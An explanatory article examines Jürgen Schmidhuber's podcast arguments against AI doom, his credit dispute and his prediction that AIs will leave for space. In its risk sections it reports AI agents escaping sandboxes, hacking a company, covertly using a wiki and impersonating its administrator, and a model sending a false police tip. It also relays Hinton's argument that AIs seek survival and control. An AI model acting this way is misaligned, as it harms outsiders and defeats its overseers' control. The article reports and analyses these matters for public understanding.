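# Jürgen Schmidhuber's Machine Learning Street Talk interviews: his case against AI doom and his dispute over credit for deep learning

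## Who Schmidhuber is and what the interviews were

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who has worked on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, since the 1980s. He is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a network design that he and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a long-form podcast on AI research, released three episodes with him between August 2023 and January 2025. In them he argues that people who warn of AI ending humanity exaggerate the danger. He also argues that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio have received credit for deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) that belongs to earlier researchers, including himself.

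Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Journalists call them the "godfathers" of AI, while Schmidhuber's admirers call him its "father". That label goes back at least to 2016, when The New York Times wrote in a headline that a grown-up AI might call him "Dad".

### Neural networks, weights and prediction

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The connection strengths are called weights, and nearly everything a network has learned is stored in them. Hamilton (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* that Hinton put the number of connections in the technology under ChatGPT at between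 500 billion and a trillion. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections.

There are too many weights to set by hand, so the network has to be trained. It produces an output, and the program compares this with the right answer and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The hard part is computing how much each weight contributed to the error, which is what backpropagation does.

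For example, suppose two connections in a row have weights of 0.5 and 2. An input of 1 becomes 0.5 after the first connection and 1 after the second. If the right answer is 2, the output is too low by 1. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by half that increase, because the second connection receives only 0.5. The same increase in the first weight raises the output by twice the increase, because the second connection doubles its input. So the first weight should move four times as far. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 2 to 2.05, which raises the output to 1.435, and repeating the procedure brings it closer to 2. The rule for multiplying effects along a chain like this is the chain rule of calculus, which Schmidhuber traces to Leibniz in 1676.

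Repeated multiplication also causes a problem in networks that have many layers or read a long sequence step by step. If each factor is 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the correction signal is left after a hundred steps, so the network learns almost nothing from the early part of the sequence. LSTM was designed to address this problem.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. People don't have to label the answers, because the text already contains them. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. They are built on the Transformer, a 2017 design that compares every part of a text with every other part. A world model also learns by prediction, but it predicts what an agent will observe next if the agent takes a particular action. A robot with a good world model can simulate a movement before making it. Schmidhuber has worked on world models since 1990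 and expects more from them than from language models alone.

### From Munich to Tokyo

Schmidhuber earned a diploma in 1987, a doctorate in 1991 and a habilitation, the German post-doctoral qualification, in 1993, all at the Technical University of Munich, according to *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, his profile at KAUST, the Saudi university where he now teaches. He says he decided in his teens to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire.

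The diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, already dealt with that project. A program that does meta-learning, or "learning to learn", gets better at learning as well as at its task. In the thesis, Schmidhuber went further, to recursive self-improvement, in which the machine also improves the way it improves, then improves that too. He said in the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that he saw no computational limits to this hierarchy of improvements except those of physics and those the logician Kurt Gödel identified in 1931.

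The work he cites most often dates from 1990 and 1991 in Munich, a period he calls his "Annus Mirabilis". The reference list that accompanies MLST's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2024) gives his dates for three ideas. Artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent for finding experiences from which its world model can still learn, is dated February 1990. A design in which one network rapidly changes the weights of another is dated March 1991, and a way of pre-training deep networks on unlabelled data is dated April 1991. He regards these as the roots of the G, the T and the P in ChatGPT (generative, Transformer, pre-trained), a claim that is part of his dispute over credit. His KAUST profile repeats his account almost point for point, so it doesn't independently support it.

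The case for LSTM is stronger. In June 1991 Hochreiter, then a student in the Munich group, analysed in his diploma thesis why correction signals fade over long sequences. The 1997 paper solved this with a memory cell whose content is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step, so that the signal neither shrinks nor grows. Small units called gates control what enters and leaves the cell. The design spread widely. MCML (2023), a Munich machine-learning centre announcing a talk by Schmidhuber, said his laboratory's networks were on more than three billion smartphones by 2017, in products such as Google's speech recognition, Apple's Siri and Facebook's automatic translation. The figure is round and comes from promotional copy, but the use of LSTM in those products is undisputed. Transformers have since replaced it in most language models.

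Schmidhuber has been scientific director of IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995, and was also a professor at the university there from 2009 to 2021. He co-founded the company NNAISENSE in 2014. In October 2021 he went to KAUST, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, to direct its AI initiative, and now co-chairs its centre for generative AI.

On 24 September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI made Schmidhuber its Chief Scientific Advisor, alongside his existing positions. He will help guide a new laboratory for recursive self-improvement, which aims, according to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), to set off "a compounding cycle of scientific discovery" that improves machine intelligence. The company traces several of its recent systems to his 1987 thesis. Schmidhuber therefore has a professional stake in building the self-improving machines he tells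 interviewers not to fear. His arguments may still be right, and Hinton and Bengio spent their careers building the technology they now warn about.

### The three episodes

Tim Scarfe runs MLST, and Keith Duggar is a regular co-host. They interviewed Schmidhuber on 15 June 2023 and released the conversation in mid-August. Scarfe later interviewed him again and released that interview in two parts, on 28 August 2024 and 16 January 2025. According to the notes to the second part, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), it was left over from the same filming as the first, so his remarks about AI in it date from August 2024 at the latest.

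| Released | Interviewers | Credit and his early inventions | Risk and the long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2023 | Scarfe and Duggar | 2:24–12:51, 20:45–47:20, 58:42–1:11:29 | 12:51–20:45 |
| 28 August 2024 | Scarfe | 1:05:48–1:21:08 | No chapter |
| 16 January 2025 | Scarfe | 5:28–15:40 | 30:50–38:05, 50:32–1:12:21 |

The 2023 episode was titled "Father of AI on its dangers", but its chapter on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) lasts less than eight minutes. The chapters on credit and on Schmidhuber's inventions of 1990 and 1991 last about fifty. The January 2025 episode has about ten minutes on this history and about half an hour on existential risk, the place of humans among advanced AIs, and the spread of AI into space.

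The sources for what he said are the recordings and the hosts' show notes. The podcast app Metacast advertises transcripts of the two later episodes, but no full transcript of the 2023 one seems to be available. The notes mix quotation with summary. In the 2023 notes, the hosts quote Schmidhuber directly as saying that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". In the next sentence they paraphrase him, saying that he supports research on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) but sees limits to it. The description of him as "cautiously optimistic" is also their paraphrase. His longest quoted remark on risk is three fragments joined by ellipses, and the notes don't show what he said between them.

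The hosts sometimes take his side in the dispute over credit. They write in their own voice that his fast-weight design "was actually the first Transformer variant", which is the sort of claim that others contest. The notes to the 2025 episode are more guarded on this point and present it as his opinion that early deep learning has been misattributed. Those notes contain no direct quotations, so their wording of his views on human–AI conflict is MLST's.

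### Spring 2023 and the split over risk

In June 2023, Schmidhuber complained about "all these letters coming out". The first recent example was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, including Bengio, who signed early.

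The second was a single sentence, released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, had not signed.

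Between the two letters, Hinton left Google so that he could talk freely about the danger. He had expected machines to stay behind people for a long time, but he "suddenly switched" his view. One reason was that GPT-4 has perhaps a hundredth as many connections as the brain but, by his estimate, holds hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, which suggests that it has a better learning algorithm. Another was that digital systems can copy what they have learned to one another almost instantly. He also feared what governments at war would do with such systems.

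Bengio changed his mind over the same months. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls looking for ChatGPT's failures at first, then growing more impressed within a month or two. His estimate for human-level AI fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He was most troubled that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He wrote the essay partly to correct the BBC, which had run a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Other outlets repeated the claim, but Bengio denies ever having said so.

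One of those outlets was Fortune, in an article of 15 June 2023, the day of the MLST recording. In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Chloe Taylor (2023) contrasted the worried executives and scientists with LeCun, who had told a press event in Paris two days earlier that the idea of a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun granted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and that engineers would make such machines safe while building them, just as they had made turbojets reliable after inventing them. He saw the idea of a machine taking over the world as a projection of human nature onto something that runs in a data centre with an off switch.

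Schmidhuber had joined the argument five weeks earlier, in an interview the Guardian published on 7 May 2023, days after news broke that Hinton had left Google. The paper reprinted the interview in its weekly edition. Josh Taylor (2023), in *Optimistic Rise Of Artificial Intelligence Is Not To Be Feared*, presented Schmidhuber as "breaking ranks" with contemporaries who feared an AI arms race. Schmidhuber held that the rise of AI was inevitable and that people should learn to embrace it. He made the same case at greater length in the MLST conversation in June.

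Schmidhuber accuses all three Turing laureates in the dispute over credit, but on the danger of AI he agrees with LeCun and disagrees with Hinton and Bengio. This makes it hard to explain his optimism as a by-product of the feud.

The laureates have not changed their positions since. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 LeCun, who has left Meta and now runs a company called AMI Labs, was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the interview, though, the headline's "zero concerns" referred to a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits. In the best known of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

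Hinton draws the opposite lesson from such incidents. In a Guardian interview published on 13 October 2026, he said people used to dismiss rogue agents as science fiction, "and it's all happened". He puts the risk of human extinction from AI within the next few decades at 10% to 20%, and compares it to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists that same day in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

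Schmidhuber last discussed AI risk in the MLST series in the January 2025 episode, in which, by the hosts' account, he dismisses fears of conflict between humans and AIs. His move to Sakana AI in September 2026 suggests that he has not changed his mind, though the company's announcement covers industry and research and does not mention extinction.

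## Why he rejected the warnings of AI doom in 2023

In the June 2023 interview, Schmidhuber gave six independent arguments against the warnings.

### Attention-seeking

Schmidhuber found it "weird" that so many letters were coming out about the dangers of AI. He argued that AI dystopias attract more attention than documentaries about AI in healthcare, and concluded that some of the letter writers "are just seeking attention".

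Some of the people warning of doom may want attention, but they can still be right. To dismiss their warnings, Schmidhuber would have to answer their reasons, and Hinton had already given one. Six weeks before the MLST recording, Chloe Taylor (2023) reported in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* that Hinton feared AI would start setting its own goals, such as gaining power.

Hinton has since explained how this could happen. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, recounts his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent agent would decide that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. More intelligence therefore helps an AI understand its instructions, but it doesn't remove the problem of subgoals. Almost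 any task is easier for an agent that keeps running and controls its surroundings, so an AI may pursue survival and control even if nobody asked it to. Hinton thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

Bengio describes his own motive in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He says he had read the arguments about AI safety before ChatGPT but did not take them seriously, and that he changed his mind when he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. Outsiders can't check either this account or Schmidhuber's suspicion.

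Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, repeated the charge when Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, asked him about the reaction to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young Anthropic researcher who had warned of existential risk. Jordan said that young people who resign from such companies know they will attract attention and get to feel virtuous, and that many of them have never done engineering work or built products for real people. Lack of experience is a better reason for doubt than vanity, but it doesn't apply to Hinton or Bengio. If motives count, they also count against optimists, including one who advises a laboratory for self-improving AI.

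### Stopping AI and channelling it

"All of this cannot be stopped", Schmidhuber said, but people can channel it in a "very natural way that is good for humankind". If he is right that nobody can stop AI, campaigning for a permanent ban is a waste of effort, though the letter of March 2023 asked only for a pause. That wouldn't make AI safe, and a dangerous technology is worse if nobody can stop it.

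In 2026 the people building the technology began asking for something similar. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

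Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI and SpaceX, which also develops AI, backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

So far the slowdown has mostly not happened. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved in one year by as much as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Schmidhuber's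 "cannot be stopped" therefore still describes what companies do. But the same companies now say they could slow down together, so the obstacle is a coordination problem of the kind governments sometimes solve.

Hinton uses nearly the same image as Schmidhuber. He told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. But Hinton wants governments to have independent evaluators test the models, whereas Schmidhuber expects customers to do most of the steering.

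### What buyers want and what they can see

Schmidhuber argues that there is a "tremendous bias towards good AI" because companies have to sell their AIs and people want to buy AIs that are good for them. He made the same argument in the January 2025 episode. It is the best of his six arguments because it describes a mechanism that could make AI safer without anyone planning it.

The mechanism works only on what customers notice. If a chatbot is rude, slow or useless, they can switch to another. But they can't see the developer's internal test results or how a model behaves with more access and less supervision, and they can't easily tell an honest model from one that has learned to give pleasing answers.

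Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought anything. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. They also made an account that seemed to belong to the wiki's administrator, replacing the Latin "e" with a Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before disclosing it, and its customers could not have taken it into account until then.

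Competition can also reward haste. Suppose two companies can each spend three more months testing a model, and customers can't see the difference. If both test, each earns 10. If only one tests, it earns 4 and its faster rival earns 14. If neither tests, each earns 8. Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by skipping the tests (14 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 4), so both skip them and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever speed wins customers and testing doesn't. If customers could see the test results and paid for safety, companies would earn more by testing, as Schmidhuber expects.

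The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This supports Schmidhuber's case, because a company with a reputation to protect published an embarrassing finding and restricted its own evaluations in response. But it had been slow to catch and report the problem. In one case, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

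In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Schmidhuber's argument predicts that a company will hold back a product that might hurt customers. But the company can still use such a model itself, and then there are no buyers to put pressure on it. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

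Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful for its estimate, on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques.

Medicine has a similar problem. Drug makers want healthy customers, but patients can't judge whether a new drug is safe, so a regulator checks. Hinton told the Atlantic that lawmakers responded well to this comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio also rejects the view that corporate self-regulation and existing laws are enough. The bias towards good AI that Schmidhuber describes is real, but it favours AI that seems good to the people paying for it, so it is reassuring only to the extent that they are well informed.

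### Hydrogen bombs

Schmidhuber said he worried far more about the hydrogen bomb, a technology some 60 years old, than about AI, because the bomb could "wipe out civilization within two hours". Such bombs already exist and everyone knows what they can do, so he concluded that people who fear AI are worrying about the wrong thing.

Schmidhuber may well be right that nuclear weapons are more dangerous than AI, but that doesn't show how large either risk is. Suppose nuclear war had a 20% chance of destroying civilisation this century and AI had a 10% chance. AI would still be a terrible danger. With chances of 0.2% and 0.1%, the order would be the same, but both risks would be far less urgent. To show that the risk from AI is small, Schmidhuber would need an estimate of it, and he doesn't offer one. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% isn't much firmer, since he called it "just gut" in an interview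 with Steven Bartlett, according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

The comparison makes more sense as advice about where to direct attention. Even then, the choice depends on how much an extra hour or dollar would reduce each danger, and it may do more to reduce the smaller one. In any case, the one-sentence statement of May 2023 named nuclear war alongside AI. The risks also overlap, since an AI that misread a radar signal could help start a nuclear war.

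According to a summary of the January 2025 episode by getAbstract, a service that condenses books and talks, Schmidhuber acknowledges that AI poses an existential risk but considers older technologies the greatest "current" threats. That version of the claim is easy to accept, but it leaves open how dangerous AI could become later.

### Cheap computers and open models

In 2023 Schmidhuber also expected open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, to bring "AI for all". His company NNAISENSE had the motto "AI∀", with the logician's symbol for "for all". He gave the fullest version of the argument in July 2026 on the Big Technology Podcast (machine-made transcript in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber*, 2026). He argued that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years and that open models match each record-breaking commercial model within a few months. He concluded that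 a few big companies won't control AI and that ordinary people will own it and run it on small computers at home.

A tenfold fall in five years means the price of computing power drops by about 37% a year and halves every 18 months. After ten years, the same power costs 1% as much. Schmidhuber reckons that a company spending $1 trillion on chips today would lose $900 billion within five years.

Schmidhuber traces his rate, a tenfold increase every five years in the computation the same money buys, back to Konrad Zuse's computer of 1941. That machine performed about one operation per second, and the same money now buys almost a billion billion. Seventeen five-year periods at his rate would give a tenth of that, so the trend has held for 85 years to within a factor of about ten. He illustrates the result with a rich acquaintance who had a telephone in his Porsche in the 1980s. Forty years later,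 people in developing countries carry far more powerful phones.

However, cheaper computing alone doesn't close the gap between rich and poor, because big companies can also buy at the lower price, and can buy more. In the forum thread *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, which quotes his forecast, one reader makes the related point that personal computers did take over from mainframes, but corporations then regained power through the cloud.

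A bigger difficulty is that "everyone" includes attackers. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who paired automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The fall in price that Schmidhuber welcomes helped to cause these attacks, though they fell short of catastrophe. The agency said they were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

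Schmidhuber had described the problem himself years earlier, in emailed answers to five questions that XiXiDu (2011) published as *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He wrote that once somebody posts a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give such AIs many different goals, "often at least partially conflicting with those of humans". A reader called jimrandomh agreed, but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded that nobody should publish the recipe. His 2023 position needs an answer to this objection, because spreading AI widely protects people from a monopoly but also makes a dangerous system impossible to recall.

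### The limits of computation

Schmidhuber argued in 2023 that some algorithms are already optimal and that "no fancy machine will ever be able to further improve them". Physics also sets limits, such as the speed of light. He concluded that every AI has fundamental limits because it is a computation.

That is correct, but the limits are far above human ability, so they offer little reassurance. Any method that sorts by comparing two items at a time needs about 18.5 million comparisons to put a million shuffled items in order, even if a superintelligence runs it. A person making one comparison a second without stopping would need seven months, while an ordinary laptop needs about a second. The speed of light, the upper limit for any signal, is about three million times the speed of the fastest signals in human nerves.

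The fear of runaway self-improvement doesn't require unlimited intelligence either. Salvaggio quotes the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Machine intelligence could reach a limit and still far exceed that of people. Schmidhuber appears to agree, since in July 2026 he predicted AIs that would go "10 to the 20 times beyond" what he has in his head. The argument from limits rules out an all-powerful AI, but few of the people he was answering had predicted one.

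### His concessions and his answers of 2011

In the same interview, Schmidhuber conceded that nobody can prove AI will stay safe, and he supported alignment research. According to the hosts, he also thought people could control the goals of advanced AIs only to a limited degree.

This makes Schmidhuber more pessimistic than Bengio about solving the control problem. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution for AI's biggest safety risks. He was still worried in November, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). Bengio believes that the control problem may have a solution but that companies are moving too fast to wait for it. Schmidhuber is calmer, even though he doubts that a complete solution exists.

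Schmidhuber had doubted warnings of AI doom since at least the LessWrong interview, published on 15 June 2011, exactly twelve years before the MLST recording. XiXiDu asked him how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, and he answered, "Low for the next few months". He may have been joking, but taken literally, his answer gives no estimate beyond those few months.

He was also asked whether an AI at or below human level could improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days. He rated the likelihood "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his group's work seemed "almost there". His main example was the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help it reach its goal.

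The machine can start with a search method by his colleague Marcus Hutter. For a given type of problem, the method takes at most (1 + ε) × *t* + *c* steps, where *t* is the time of the fastest program with a provable time bound, ε is as small as one likes and *c* is a constant. For a large enough problem *c* hardly matters, but *c* can be enormous. A reader called Manfred pointed out that a brute-force search for a program of up to a megabyte involves numbers like 2 to the power of a million, which has about 300,000 digits. Schmidhuber acknowledged in the interview, and again on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that the constant is too large to ignore for many everyday problems. "Almost there" was therefore a big overstatement in 2011. Today's self-improvement efforts instead have language models write code and help with research, so the failure of his timetable is weak evidence about theirs.

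He also wrote in 2011 that all attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". Users would give their AIs different goals, and physics and the supply of resources would determine which AIs multiplied. The survivors would then define which values were "good". This fits badly with the commercial argument of 2023, in which the AIs that spread are those people want to buy. The AIs best at multiplying will be the ones people want to buy only as long as AIs need customers to spread.

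When asked to compare AI with other existential risks, Schmidhuber guessed that the risks from AI were "less predictable". If they are, it is hard to rank them below the hydrogen bomb with any confidence, except for the present.

Most of his reassurance concerns the present and the next decade or so. He argues that the bombs are the greater danger now, that buyers will favour helpful AIs as long as AIs are products, and that computing will be a hundred times cheaper in ten years if the trend continues. In July 2026 he added that robots had improved perhaps threefold in 25 years and that no AI could yet do a plumber's job. About the long term, he says that nobody can stop AI, that its limits are far above human ability, that nobody can prove it safe and that people will have limited control over its goals. Hinton and Bengio could accept nearly all of that, so his long-term optimism has to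 rest on a different claim, that advanced AIs will have little interest in harming humans.

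## The prediction that AIs will lose interest in humans and move into space

Schmidhuber bases that claim on a forecast of what advanced AIs will want. He expects them to be curious at first about life and human civilisation, because that is where they came from. Once they understand people, he predicts, they will find one another more interesting and leave for space, where nearly all the matter and energy is. People will stay behind and play little part in what follows.

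### Ten years of the same forecast

At the WIRED2016 conference, Schmidhuber predicted "trillions of self-replicating robot factories on the asteroid belt" by 2050 and said AI would colonise the galaxy a few million years later. Futurism's headline, *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, conflates the two dates. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so machines moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a million years, which is within his timescale. The 2050 date depends on when somebody builds the first factory that can copy itself. One factory becomes a trillion after forty doublings, which would take 20 years at six months each, so the first factory would have to be running by 2030.

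He gave his reasons most clearly in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), where he said that AIs smarter than people would be "super interested in us" until they understood life and civilisation. Then they would care more about their own kind, and they would emigrate because space has a billion times more sunlight than Earth. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018, he predicted trillions of different types of AI and said they would have plenty of time to fill the universe, despite the speed-of-light limit, because it is still young.

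In a post mocking the title "father of AI", Braun quoted a May 2023 Guardian subheading which said that AI "will pay no attention to people". The subheading leaves out the period of curiosity in Schmidhuber's prediction. Schmidhuber recorded the MLST interview a month later. The hosts' summary in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber* describes humankind as a possible stepping stone to spacefaring machine life with little interest in humanity. In the notes to the January 2025 episode, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, the hosts go further and write that AI scientists will be "motivated to protect life rather than harm it". In 2017 Schmidhuber had claimed only that they would be interested in life.

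By July 2026, he no longer gave a date. In the StationLM transcript of his Big Technology interview, he says the expansion will begin on Earth "in the not so distant future", with a robot just smart enough to learn to operate all existing machines. Such a robot could build more of its own kind. He now expects the machines to go to Mercury before the Moon, and he blames the delay on robot bodies. Some 20 years ago, a baby-like robot that invented its own experiments would break a finger tendon after about three of them, and a technician had to fix it.

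He repeated the point that month to Der Spiegel. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) reports his hope for a "civilization of machines" that can replicate and optimise themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026), from September, says that full self-improvement will need self-improving hardware as well as software. So he has dropped the date and changed the first destination, but he still gives AIs the same motives, which come from his own research.

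### How artificial curiosity works

Artificial curiosity, in its 1990 form, uses two neural networks. A controller chooses actions, and a world model learns to predict their results. The controller is rewarded for the world model's prediction error, so it learns to choose actions whose results the world model can't yet predict. Schmidhuber (2024) says in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* that the two networks "are fighting each other". GANs, a later design, also use two competing networks, and this similarity is part of his dispute over credit.

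The trouble with this rule is noise. Nobody can learn to predict the static on an untuned television, so the error stays high and the agent could watch static for ever. Schmidhuber later changed the reward from the error itself to the fall in the error:

| What the agent watches | Error before | Error after | Reward under the 1990 rule | Reward under the later rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
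| A learnable pattern, early on | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The same pattern, later | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

Under the 1990 rule the agent always chooses the noise, but the later rule gives no reward for noise, so the agent chooses the pattern. The reward for the pattern is 0.5 while the agent is learning it and only 0.02 once the agent has nearly mastered it, so the agent moves on. The rewards from a fixed pattern can never add up to more than the initial error, here 0.8, because the error can't fall below zero.

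Schmidhuber also describes the reward as compression progress, meaning the memory saved by each new insight. A video of falling apples takes a lot of memory if a computer stores every frame separately. A computer that has learned how things fall can predict most of each frame from the ones before and store only the deviations. He considers all of science a history of such savings, from Kepler's work on the planets to Newton's gravity and Einstein's relativity. Schmidhuber believes the same drive can explain essential aspects of art, music and jokes, according to *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010).

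Life and civilisation are full of patterns that an AI could learn, so a curious AI would study them eagerly, but its interest would fade as it learned them. Schmidhuber told Fridman that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it, as anyone does with things they understand. People keep doing new things, which would renew some of the interest, but a civilisation of faster minds would probably produce novelty faster, so curiosity alone can't protect people permanently.

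AIs' curiosity about humans may not protect people even while it lasts, because an agent that earns reward by learning can learn by breaking things. In his interview with The Hindu, Schmidhuber mentions that parents punish children who use a lens to burn ants. Those children are curious about ants, and they need some other value to make them stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people solve alignment first, raised a different objection at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Schmidhuber had proposed there that compression progress was the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. In the question session, Yudkowsky said it would instead lead the AI to build a device that encrypts very regular data and then reveals the key.

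Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros. Without the key, the result looks like a million random bits, and the AI can't shorten it. With a key of perhaps 256 bits, the AI can replace the whole stream with a short description. That is a huge gain in compression, and the device can repeat it indefinitely with new keys. An AI whose only goal was compression progress would choose this over studying people, even at the start.

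*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), published in a conference volume that Schmidhuber co-edited, made the broader case against giving an AI a simple goal. One reader in the forum thread *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* objected to Yudkowsky's idea that such an agent would explore first and then settle into tedious exploitation. The reader argued that exploration would last a very long time, because working out how to expand through the galaxy takes enormous experiments. That may be true, but the agent would be exploring the galaxy rather than people.

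Schmidhuber can answer that curiosity is only part of his design. His robots also receive negative rewards when they hit an obstacle or run low on power, and positive rewards when they recharge. If so, how AIs treat humans depends on the other rewards and on who sets them. He says in the 2024 talk that AIs that aren't free to set their own goals will never be as smart as those that are, so he doesn't expect people to stay in charge of those rewards.

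### Ants, frogs and attention to one's own kind

The rest of his argument is about similarity rather than curiosity. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said that most beings are interested mainly in those similar to themselves, because they can work with or compete against them. Politicians, for example, pay attention to other politicians, and frogs to other frogs. He also said that people are smarter than ants but don't want to kill them all, and claimed that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans.

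The claim somewhat overstates how much ants weigh. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022) that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or some 2.5 million for every person. The carbon in their bodies weighs about 12 million tonnes, roughly a fifth as much as the carbon in human bodies. Schmidhuber is still right that ants have done well on a planet that people dominate.

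Ants have survived alongside humans because they are tiny, breed quickly and can live almost anywhere. Even so, builders destroy their nests without meaning them any harm. Humans would be much easier to harm by accident, because they need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. Frogs are a worse example for Schmidhuber. When The Hindu asked whether people could go the way of the Neanderthals, he answered that there are "lots of frogs out there". Luedtke and colleagues found in *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (2023) that about two in five amphibian species face extinction, and most amphibians are frogs. The most common threat is habitat loss. Schmidhuber conceded in the same answer that people have accidentally exterminated many species they didn't know about.

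Schmidhuber's own account of conflict also gives a reason to worry. He said people should fear others when they share goals and have to fight over them. Early AIs would want electricity, chips and factories, which people also want.

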